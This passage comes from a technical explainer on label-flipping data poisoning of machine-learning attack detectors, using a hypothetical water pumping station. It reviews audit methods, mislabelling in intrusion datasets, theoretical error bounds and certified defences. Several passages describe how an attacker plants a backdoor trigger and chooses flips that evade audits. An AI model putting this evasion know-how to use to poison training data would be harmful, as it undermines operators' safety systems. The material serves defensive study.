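Better detection scores didn't always produce safer models. *Confident learning*, a standard method that finds labels to which a model assigns low probability, had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype test on the dog-to-cat flips, 0.959 against 0.951. When both methods deleted the same number of images, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the prototype test. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only the images ranked most suspicious.

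Dey and Islam then gave an attacker the defender's scoring program and limited them to flips that would look ordinary. With a fixed allowance for false alarms, the prototype test caught 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the cruder neighbour test caught 58.5% of them. The neighbour test was also harder to evade. At one level of stealth, the attacker could find 579 flips that passed the prototype test but only five that passed the neighbour test.

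Switching to a different test made little difference to the trigger's success once the defender had retrained. When each test deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour test caught 45.0% of the flips made by the attacker evading the prototype test, and the prototype test caught 28.4%, but the trigger's success rate differed by only about two percentage points. But hiding made the attack much weaker. The trigger worked on 14% to 24% of dogs after these audits and only four or five points more often without an audit, compared with 94.7% for the attacker who didn't try to hide. An attacker who redesigned the whole attack around the audit might give up less of the trigger's success, since the one tested here could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to.

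An attacker can hide false labels more easily when the classes overlap more. Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the target label and still match at least half of their neighbours. They found 265 dog images that could be labelled "cat" this way, but no truck images that could be labelled "deer". Two other pairs had counts of 72 and 82, and about a quarter of the backdoor's success survived on each of the three pairs with a nonzero count. The count understates the danger, because neighbouring images with flipped labels make one another look normal. The comparison also rests on only one tested pair with a count of zero.

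These tests all used small photographs, and DINOv2 was already very good at recognising the ten kinds of object in them. Dey and Islam note that it might not group industrial images as well, but they didn't test this. Pressure readings are even less like the data it was trained on.

### Features that never saw a sensor label

A pumping station may already have features that don't depend on labels. For example, a window's average pressure is the same whether its label is true or false. The 561 features of the phone-motion dataset don't depend on labels either. Operators could also train a network to predict a hidden stretch of readings from those around it, then use the network's internal layer as features. This requires plenty of recordings but no labels, so an attacker who can only falsify labels can't affect it. An attacker who can also alter readings could poison these features.

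Features that group windows by cause are harder to find. The neighbour test can flag a falsely labelled dog because a dog looks like other dogs, but a valve closed by an intruder may look just like one closed by a maintenance crew. Adding the workstation's command log to the features could help if the intruder can't edit it.

Such tests may overstate how well false labels can be found when they use public security datasets. Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) examined five widely used network datasets in *Pillars of Sand* and found almost no overlap between most kinds of attack and benign traffic. A small neural network could distinguish nearly every class with over 95% accuracy after training on 200 examples. Flipped labels would be easy to find in data like these, as they were in the vehicle dataset. They may be harder to find in data from real attacks, because intruders have good reason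 to make their activity resemble normal traffic.

### Testing each source of records

Operators can also judge records in groups. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, assume that an attacker controls only some of the devices and that the system reliably tracks which device sent each record. For each device, they train one model with its data and one without. If the model trained without the device's data does better on a trusted set, they discard that data.

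Removing an honest device can also change the score slightly, so the researchers first measure how much the score changes when they remove data known to be good. They discard a device only if removing it improves the score by more than the average change in these trials plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one honest device in six would still exceed that limit by chance. A stricter limit would keep more honest devices but miss weaker attacks.

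In a simulation with ten honest devices, two dishonest ones and 1,200 training records, the method needed at least 100 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 380, it did nearly as well as perfect detection. In another test, with 300 trusted records, it still helped when 70% of the devices were dishonest. The data were artificial and had only two features, and the attack changed features as well as labels. Each simulated device was either entirely honest or entirely dishonest, which makes the groups easier to judge.

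Without a trusted set, the method splits each device's records between training and evaluation. To judge a device, it must leave that device's records out of both. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an example in which removing a dishonest source from training alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the source's false labels were still part of the evaluation. Removing the source from both raised accuracy to 93%. This version of the method stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned.

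A device that supplies false labels can hide another that does the same. In a simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, device A's false labels shifted the model's boundary, and device B supplied false labels that agreed with the shifted boundary but not with the true one. Removing A moved the boundary back, so B's labels counted as errors. Accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A's labels appear correct. The method still caught B, so Baracaldo and colleagues recommend checking every remaining device again after each removal. With 20 devices, this could raise the number of tests from about 20 to several hundred, and each test requires training a model.

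For false labels, it often makes more sense to group records by who or what labelled them than by device. If one analyst labels the readings of all 20 sensors, that analyst's false labels are spread over every device, so removing any one device's records makes little difference. Grouping by analyst would put those labels in one group, if the station has several analysts and records who entered each label.

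Even then, the test could miss a targeted attack. Fifty false valve labels might change overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, and 380 trusted windows drawn at random would contain about two valve attacks. The operators would need a trusted set with many more valve attacks, and a separate score for that class. If the dishonest analyst had labelled every valve window, removing those labels would also leave the detector with no examples of valve manipulation. The detector might miss valve attacks with or without that analyst's data, in which case the test would show no improvement and the operators would keep the false labels.

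### Comparing sensors with each other and with physics

Physical sensors allow a check that photographs don't. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise its level, so over a short period

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

Suppose a tank with an area of 9 square metres takes in 36 cubic metres an hour and releases 18. Its level should rise by 2 metres an hour, or about 33 centimetres in ten minutes. If the level sensor shows no change during that time, at least one of the readings is probably wrong, and a "normal" label on data from that period is worth rechecking. A second level sensor would allow a similar check without the calculation.

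Using the equation is inexpensive if the plant already measures flow and level, although the check must allow for leaks, sensor drift and timing errors. A second sensor costs more to buy and maintain. It also adds less protection if both sensors send their readings through the same controller, because an intruder there can forge both readings. An attacker can defeat the equation check by forging flow and level readings that satisfy the equation, or by keeping every discrepancy within the allowed error.

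These comparisons test whether the readings are consistent, but they don't test the label directly. They could expose an attack like the one on the SWaT water plant in which the attackers held a tank's reported level at a fixed value. They wouldn't expose an intruder who physically closes a valve, because the flow and pressure would then change as physics predicts. A broken flow meter would also fail the check, even if nobody had attacked the plant.

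### Asking someone else to label the data

A second labeller can catch a false label that agrees with all its neighbours, but only by seeing evidence that the first labeller didn't control. Two analysts who consult the same maintenance schedule will both label a valve attack "normal" if the intruder timed the attack to coincide with scheduled maintenance. At the pumping station, the second analyst might use the workstation's logs and label the windows without seeing the first analyst's answers. An attacker would then have to deceive or bribe both analysts, or falsify both kinds of evidence.

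Checking every window this way could double the cost of labelling, so operators may prefer to check a sample. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels among 30,908 images, which was 8.09%. Its best method typically needed 1,394 checks to get within two percentage points of that share. The 50 false valve labels make up 0.5% of the station's dataset, so an estimate with a two-point margin of error could easily miss them unless the operators sampled each kind of event separately.

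A language or vision model would be a cheaper second labeller, but the automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) flagged 17% of one group of images as mislabelled when the true figure was 32%, and they caught only 40% of the wrong labels. Their mistakes also varied with the kind of image, so an attacker might look for kinds of event that the model usually gets wrong. In the same study, a human annotator who was asked to label 200 images without seeing the existing labels could decide on only 143. An annotator would presumably leave many more pressure traces undecided unless they also had logs or video.

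### How many labels are wrong without an attacker

Published audits of intrusion-detection datasets have found many false labels that seem to be honest mistakes. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined CIC-IDS2017, the network dataset used in several of the label-flipping experiments, and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of its records.

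Many of the problems came from the program that divided traffic into flows. It ended a flow as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending, although a connection closes only after both sides have finished. The leftover messages became separate flows with the same label as the original, and made up about a quarter of the dataset. The error also sometimes swapped a flow's source and destination. The dataset's makers had labelled attacks by time and address, so some attack flows with swapped addresses got the label "benign".

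The labelling rule also caused mistakes, because it marked everything between attacker and victim during an attack as malicious, including connections that carried no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these flows as "attempted" attacks. For some classes, the table shows how many flows there were after they repaired the flows and how many were left after they removed the attempted attacks.

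| Kind of attack | Labelled as attacks | Left after removing attempts | Share relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 | 96% |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,365 | 151 | 89% |
| Botnet traffic | 2,208 | 738 | 67% |
| Slowhttptest (tying up a web server with slow, partial requests) | 5,109 | 1,742 | 66% |
| Hulk (flooding a web server) | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.4% |
| All attack classes | 442,952 | 433,849 | 2.1% |

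The last row is the sum of the classes. The paper instead lists 447,362 attempted flows, which is more than all the attack flows combined. This is probably an error, because it is exactly the number of flows the benign class lost in the earlier repair.

Whether all 9,103 relabelled flows had false labels depends on what "attack" means. A failed connection from an infected computer is arguably part of an attack. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector processing one flow at a time can't identify such a connection as part of an attack, so it shouldn't be trained to classify empty connections as attacks.

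A random forest trained on the original data had 45% recall for botnet traffic, and one trained on the corrected data had 99%, although the corrections had also changed the test labels. Overall accuracy was 99% both times, so it did not reveal the problem. Researchers still use the dataset widely, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which starts from a corrected release and also removes duplicate flows and flows with conflicting labels.

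Other datasets have similar faults. *Pillars of Sand* covered 67 classes of attack in five datasets, including CIC-IDS2017. More than half of the flows were mislabelled in six classes, and a smaller share in 14 others. These counts of classes don't show the share of all labels that are wrong. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, attributes much of the mislabelling to labelling by time and address, and also found datasets whose timestamps didn't match their documentation.

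Software that looks for label errors can miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled document images, found frequent errors that followed the same pattern in the training and test data. A model trained on those labels learned the mistaken rule and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so the audit had to rely on people to find them. Software can miss an attacker's false labels for the same reason if the attacker falsifies a whole class.

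### How honest mistakes give an attacker cover

Suppose the pumping station's analysts mislabel about 2% of windows by mistake, or 200 of the 10,000. An attacker who flips 50 more labels raises the total to 250. If the operators know their usual error rate only to within two percentage points, they would expect anything up to 400 false labels, so 250 wouldn't worry them.

Double labelling has the same problem. If two honest analysts each independently mislabel 2% of windows, they will disagree on about 390. The 50 valve windows would add roughly 50 more disagreements. A team that settles disagreements quickly, or keeps the first analyst's label when in doubt, could miss many of the false labels.

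The valve flips should stand out more if the operators count errors by class. At a 2% error rate, they would expect only one false label among 50 valve windows. But accidental errors aren't always spread evenly. In CIC-IDS2017, one labelling rule put about 2% of all attack flows in doubt, but 96% of the cross-site scripting flows. Finding nearly every label in one class wrong is a good reason to investigate, but not proof that anyone attacked the dataset.

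If the station labels windows from an attack log, the operators can reapply the labeling rule to the log and see which false labels it reproduces. False labels that don't follow from the log suggest that someone edited the label file or that the labeling program failed. Those that do follow from it could still be deliberate, because an attacker may have changed the log. Engelen and colleagues found that the published attack times for CIC-IDS2017 were imprecise and had to adjust them to reproduce the dataset's labels. In a dataset like that, a start time that an attacker had moved by a few minutes would look like a careless mistake.

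An older signed copy of the log would show whether the time had changed since that copy was signed. The operators could also check whether one analyst's errors always hide the same kind of attack, and whether that analyst makes similar mistakes on other windows. A poorly trained analyst might produce the same pattern as a dishonest one. In either case, the operators can correct the valve labels and have a different analyst label new valve windows from separate evidence while they investigate.

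## Limits that can be proved

No audit is guaranteed to find every false label, so a detector may have to learn from some that remain. For several kinds of faulty labelling oracle, mathematicians have worked out how much error is unavoidable even with the best learning method.

Researchers write η (eta) for the share of training examples that chance or an attacker corrupts. At the pumping station, an η of 1% means 100 of the 10,000 windows. Some of the results also depend on the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of detectors is. It is the largest number of examples to which the family can give every possible combination of labels. A straight line can split three points on a page into "attack" and "normal" in all eight ways, provided they aren't in a row, but there is no set of four points that it can split in all 16 ways, so its VC dimension is 3. A linear detector's VC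 dimension is the number of features plus one, or 21 for a detector with 20 features.

### Labels that are wrong by chance

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied accidental label errors. Their model flips each label with probability η, independently of the other labels and of the record's contents. If η is below one half, a learner choosing from a finite list of rules can get arbitrarily close to the true rule, given enough examples, by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

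This works because random mistakes count against every rule. A rule that is wrong about a share e of the records disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η)

If 1% of labels are flipped, the true rule disagrees with 1% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong about 5% of records disagrees with 5.9%. If 40% are flipped, the rates are 40% and 41%. The gap is then about a fifth as wide, and the learner needs roughly 24 times as many examples to detect it. If half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about the true rule, and if more than half are flipped, they describe its opposite.

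Angluin and Laird also showed that searching for the best rule can take an impractical amount of computing. The assumption that labels are flipped independently is a bigger problem for an operator worried about attackers. A hundred flips scattered at random do little lasting harm, but an attacker would concentrate them on the same kind of window.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, each training example has a probability η of coming from an attacker, who can make up both the features and the label. The attacker knows the true rule and the state of the learning program, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 1.01% when η is 1%. The result applies to almost any family of rules and any number of training examples.

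Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. In a simplified version for the pumping station, the attacker supplies 100 of the 10,000 windows, and the other 9,900 are honest. About 100 of the honest windows, or 1.01%, show one rare kind of event. The attacker's 100 windows show the same kind of event but carry the opposite label. The learner now has 100 of these windows labelled "attack" and 100 labelled "normal", and it would have exactly the same data if the honest and false labels were swapped. Whichever label it chooses for these events, it is wrong about all of them in one of the two situations.

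An attacker who can choose which records to corrupt does about twice as much damage as one who cannot. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this attacker, who sees the whole honest dataset before replacing a share η of it. The unavoidable error becomes 2η, or 2% when η is 1%. If 200 of the station's windows show the rare event, the attacker can turn 100 of them into counterexamples, which again leaves 100 on each side. Editing stored labels had the same advantage over adding new records.

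That attack changes only labels, so the stronger attacker gained nothing from the ability to rewrite readings. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that this is true only for detectors that always give the same answer to the same input. A detector that answers at random when the labels are evenly split can do better, because it is wrong half the time in both situations instead of always in one. If the detector can answer at random, the unavoidable error is η against an attacker who can change only labels and 1.5η against one who can replace whole records.

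| Who causes the errors | What they can corrupt | Unavoidable error, fixed answers | Unavoidable error, randomised answers | The same at η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Labels, independently | None, given enough examples | None, given enough examples | 0% |
| Attacker at randomly chosen positions | Whole records | η/(1 − η) | Half of that | 1.01% and 0.51% |
| Attacker who picks the records | Labels only | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |
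| Attacker who picks the records | Whole records | 2η | 1.5η | 2% and 1.5% |

These are worst-case figures for the best possible learner, and an ordinary detector may do worse. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes η as essentially a lower bound on the error under attacks like these, though Blanc's randomised detectors get below it by at most a factor of two.

The difference between 1% and 1.5% matters to a plant that relies more on its sensors than on its analysts. Blanc proves that a learner can get back to 1%, even against an attacker who replaces whole records, if it also has enough unaltered, unlabelled recordings. Randomising the alarm may not be necessary, because the fixed-answer limits depend on the same input appearing many times. Blanc shows that when no single input is common, as is likely with raw sensor readings, a detector with fixed answers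 can do about as well as a randomised one.

### Why one chosen case is easier to attack

All these limits are averages over the windows a detector will process. An intruder planning a single valve manipulation cares about only one window and can use the whole budget on it.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, analysed an attacker who sees the training data and the future test case, then replaces a share η of the data to make the detector wrong about that case. When the test case is drawn at random and some rule in the family is always right, the lowest achievable error rate under this attack is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The station's linear detector has d = 21, so with η = 1%, dη is 21%.

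Their proof also shows where the extra damage comes from. Suppose the station records 21 kinds of window, and a linear detector could label them in any combination. One kind makes up 90% of the data, and each of the other 20 makes up 0.5%, or about 50 windows. With 100 changes, the attacker can relabel every example of any one rare kind. The labels on the other kinds give no information about the correct label for that kind, because every combination is possible. A detector that fits the false labels misclassifies that kind, and one that ignores them can only guess.

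Each such attack corrupts what the detector learns about 0.5% of windows, well within the 2% limit on average error. But the attacker picks the kind of window after seeing the case, so all 20 kinds, which together make up 10% of windows, are vulnerable. Whatever learning method the station uses, for some set of true labels the attacker succeeds on at least half of these windows, or about 5% of all windows. This attacker changes only labels. The matching upper limit also covers attackers who replace whole records, so the limit is of order dη for both kinds of attacker.

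The 21% leaves out a constant multiplier, so it is not a prediction. The constants in Hanneke and colleagues' general proof put the error between 0.66% and 882%, and the upper limit is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Their method splits the data into many small parts, trains a detector on each and takes a vote. For the station it would train 700 detectors on about 14 windows each, which is too few for 20 features. The upper limit drops below 100% only when the attacker can change at most 11 of the 10,000 windows, and it is 8.8% when the attacker can change one. The researchers didn't try to find the best constants, so the true figures may be much more favourable.

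An attacker can do more damage if no rule in the family is right about every window, which is likely at a pumping station where a crew and an intruder can produce the same readings. Suppose 1,000 training windows look identical, and 505 of them are normal and 495 are attacks. A detector that follows the majority labels all such windows "normal" and is wrong 49.5% of the time. An attacker who knows that the next such window will be normal can flip six labels to make "attack" the majority, and can leave the labels alone if the next one will be an attack. With at most six flips, the attacker can therefore make the detector wrong every time.

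Randomness helps here too, because a detector that changes its odds gradually has no threshold that six flips could push it across. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best randomised learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most an amount on the order of √(dη). For the station's detector that is √0.21, or about 46 percentage points, again ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the learner's random choices in advance.

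### Certificates for single decisions

An operator may prefer a guarantee about the decision in front of them to a limit that covers every possible dataset. A *certificate* is a number attached to one prediction. If it is 14, changing any 14 or fewer training labels would not change the prediction. So if at most 14 labels are false, the detector gives the same answer as it would have given with true ones, though that answer may still be wrong.

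Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, get certificates by adding noise of their own. In principle, the defender trains the detector many times, each time flipping every label with probability q, and takes a majority vote. An attacker's few flips are hard to distinguish from this noise, so they can shift the vote only slightly. If a share p of the votes goes to the winner, the decision survives r flips as long as

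r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

With 99% of the votes, this certifies 19 flips at a q of 40% and none at a q of 10%. More noise therefore certifies more flips for the same vote, but it also makes the votes less decisive, so the defender has to balance the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a more compute-intensive calculation that certifies about twice as many flips.

The method avoids all the retraining by using a linear detector on features learned without the suspect labels. Each training label then has a fixed weight in the decision, so a guaranteed minimum for the winning share can be calculated directly. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, 81.3% of test images were both classified correctly and certified against at least 23 flips. Without a defence, more than 99% of the test images could be successfully attacked with 23 flips or fewer.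 On CIFAR-10, half the test images were both correct and certified at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The certificates allow the attacker to choose a different set of flips for each image, so a single set of 175 flips would probably do less damage than these figures allow.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a vote that is easier to check by hand. It splits the training records into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and takes the most common answer. Suppose 50 models vote on a window, 40 for "attack" and 10 for "normal". Each false label is in one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. With 14 false labels, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the answer is still "attack", but a fifteenth could produce a tie.

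The records must be divided into groups without using their labels. Otherwise, flipping a label could move a record from one group to another and affect two models. Levine and Feizi sort the records with their labels removed and assign them to groups in order. They also let every model use features learned from all the records, which is safe only if the attacker can't alter the readings. Against an attacker who can add or remove whole records, each model has to learn from its own group alone, which makes a large difference on CIFAR-10.

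| Number of models | Label flips survived by half the test images | Accuracy | Added or removed records survived by half the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 9 | 70.2% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 5 | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | Not reached | 44.5% |

A certificate can't cover more flipped labels than half the number of models, so a defender needs many models to withstand many flips. But each model then has fewer labels to learn from. With 50 models, the station could give each one about 200 windows, and on average only one of those would show valve manipulation.

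### Looking inside the model

Partition voting assumes that a single false label is enough to change a model's vote. This is often too pessimistic. An *exact certificate* replaces the assumption with a calculation of how many flipped labels the model can withstand.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) introduced the first such certificate for neural networks, a method called LabelCert. It relies on a very wide neural network behaving like a support vector machine with a particular kernel. The conditions for training that machine can be written as equations, so a solver can search over label flips and trained models together. The search is slow, which limits the method in practice to datasets about the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer, two collections of linked research papers.

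*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that LabelCert can handle only two-class problems with 20 to 40 labels. The paper compares LabelCert with a newer method on a two-class version of Cora-ML, for attackers who can flip 5% or 10% of the labels, which is between one and four flips. The newer method came close to LabelCert at 5%, did better at 10%, and works on far larger graphs. It can outperform LabelCert, whose certificate is exact, because the two methods certify different models, and one model may be more robust than the other.

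*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much faster calculation. If the defender limits how closely the model can fit its training data, every training label gets the same weight in the support vector machine. A two-class decision then depends on a sum in which each label counts according to how similar its record is to the new one. Suppose five training windows contribute 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1, for a total of 7, and a positive total means "attack". The attacker does best by flipping the label that contributes most. One flip lowers the total to 1 and a second lowers it to −5, so no single flip can change the decision, but two can.

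On CIFAR-10, this approach still certified some correct predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's method certified none beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined their calculation with partition voting. Ten models with exact certificates withstood a median of 219 flips, against 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind, so splitting the data into very many groups may be wasteful. However, Levine and Feizi reported 392 flips with different models, so the combined method is not clearly better than theirs. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and limiting how closely a model fits its data can reduce accuracy somewhat.

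Adversarial training may help against the attacks it prepares for, but it offers no certificate. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents FLORAL, which treats training as a game in which a simulated attacker falsifies the labels of influential examples and a support vector machine learns to recover. The researchers compared FLORAL with other robust methods and with RoBERTa, a language model, and also tested it against two attacks, ALFA and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues. FLORAL kept higher accuracy than the competing methods as the attacker falsified more labels. The attacks in these tests aim to raise the overall error, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to hide one kind of event.

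### Why every guarantee needs a budget

Any certificate that a useful detector will withstand false training labels holds only up to some number of flipped labels. A useful detector has to change its answers when enough of its training labels change, so an attacker who can flip enough labels can always change the detector's answers. A detector that always answers "normal" would be useless, although it would withstand any number of false labels, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out about constant classifiers in general.

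Operators can't tell from the dataset whether the attacker has stayed within that number. Angluin and Laird could estimate the error rate from noisy labels, but only by assuming that mistakes were random and affected fewer than half the examples. Operators facing an attacker have to judge the attacker's budget from who could access the labels and how often.

Counting individual labels can make that judgement too optimistic. When an attack log supplies the labels, one false entry can mislabel hundreds of windows, far more than a certificate for 14 flips covers. The operators could put all the windows from one day into the same group. Falsifying a whole day's labels would then change only one model's vote, and a 40-to-10 decision would survive 14 falsified days. If the station had enough analysts, grouping by analyst would likewise limit each dishonest analyst to changing one model's vote.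 Neither arrangement helps if one attacker controls the labels on every day or for every group.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that subpopulation attacks are impossible to defend against under some assumptions. For example, if a detector judges each group by that group's own labels, an attacker needs only a few false labels to outvote the true ones in a small group. The result doesn't rule out a defence that uses other evidence, such as a trusted set, or a detector that learns about one group from others.

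### When a whole class has false labels

If the oracle labels all 50 valve-manipulation windows "normal", only 0.5% of the station's labels are false, which is within a budget of 1%. The detector can then miss every valve attack and still satisfy the average guarantee, because its error rate is 0.5% and the worst-case theory allows 2%. Within the valve class, all the labels are false, and the learner has no means of detecting that they should be reversed.

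A station where valve manipulation is an attack and the oracle falsely labels it harmless can produce exactly the same file as a station where those valve movements are harmless and the oracle labels them correctly. Any learning method that uses only the file has to treat the two stations alike, however much computing power it has.

Adding models to a partition vote doesn't solve the problem either. The station has only 50 valve windows, all falsely labelled, so at most 50 models can train on one. Any models without a valve window would have to recognise valve attacks from their resemblance to other attacks.

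If valve manipulation disturbs the pressure in much the same way as the 450 other attack windows, a simple detector may be unable to learn from the false labels that valve manipulation is normal, and will still raise the alarm. A more flexible detector could learn to ignore it. But the simple detector may also raise a false alarm when a maintenance crew closes the same valve.
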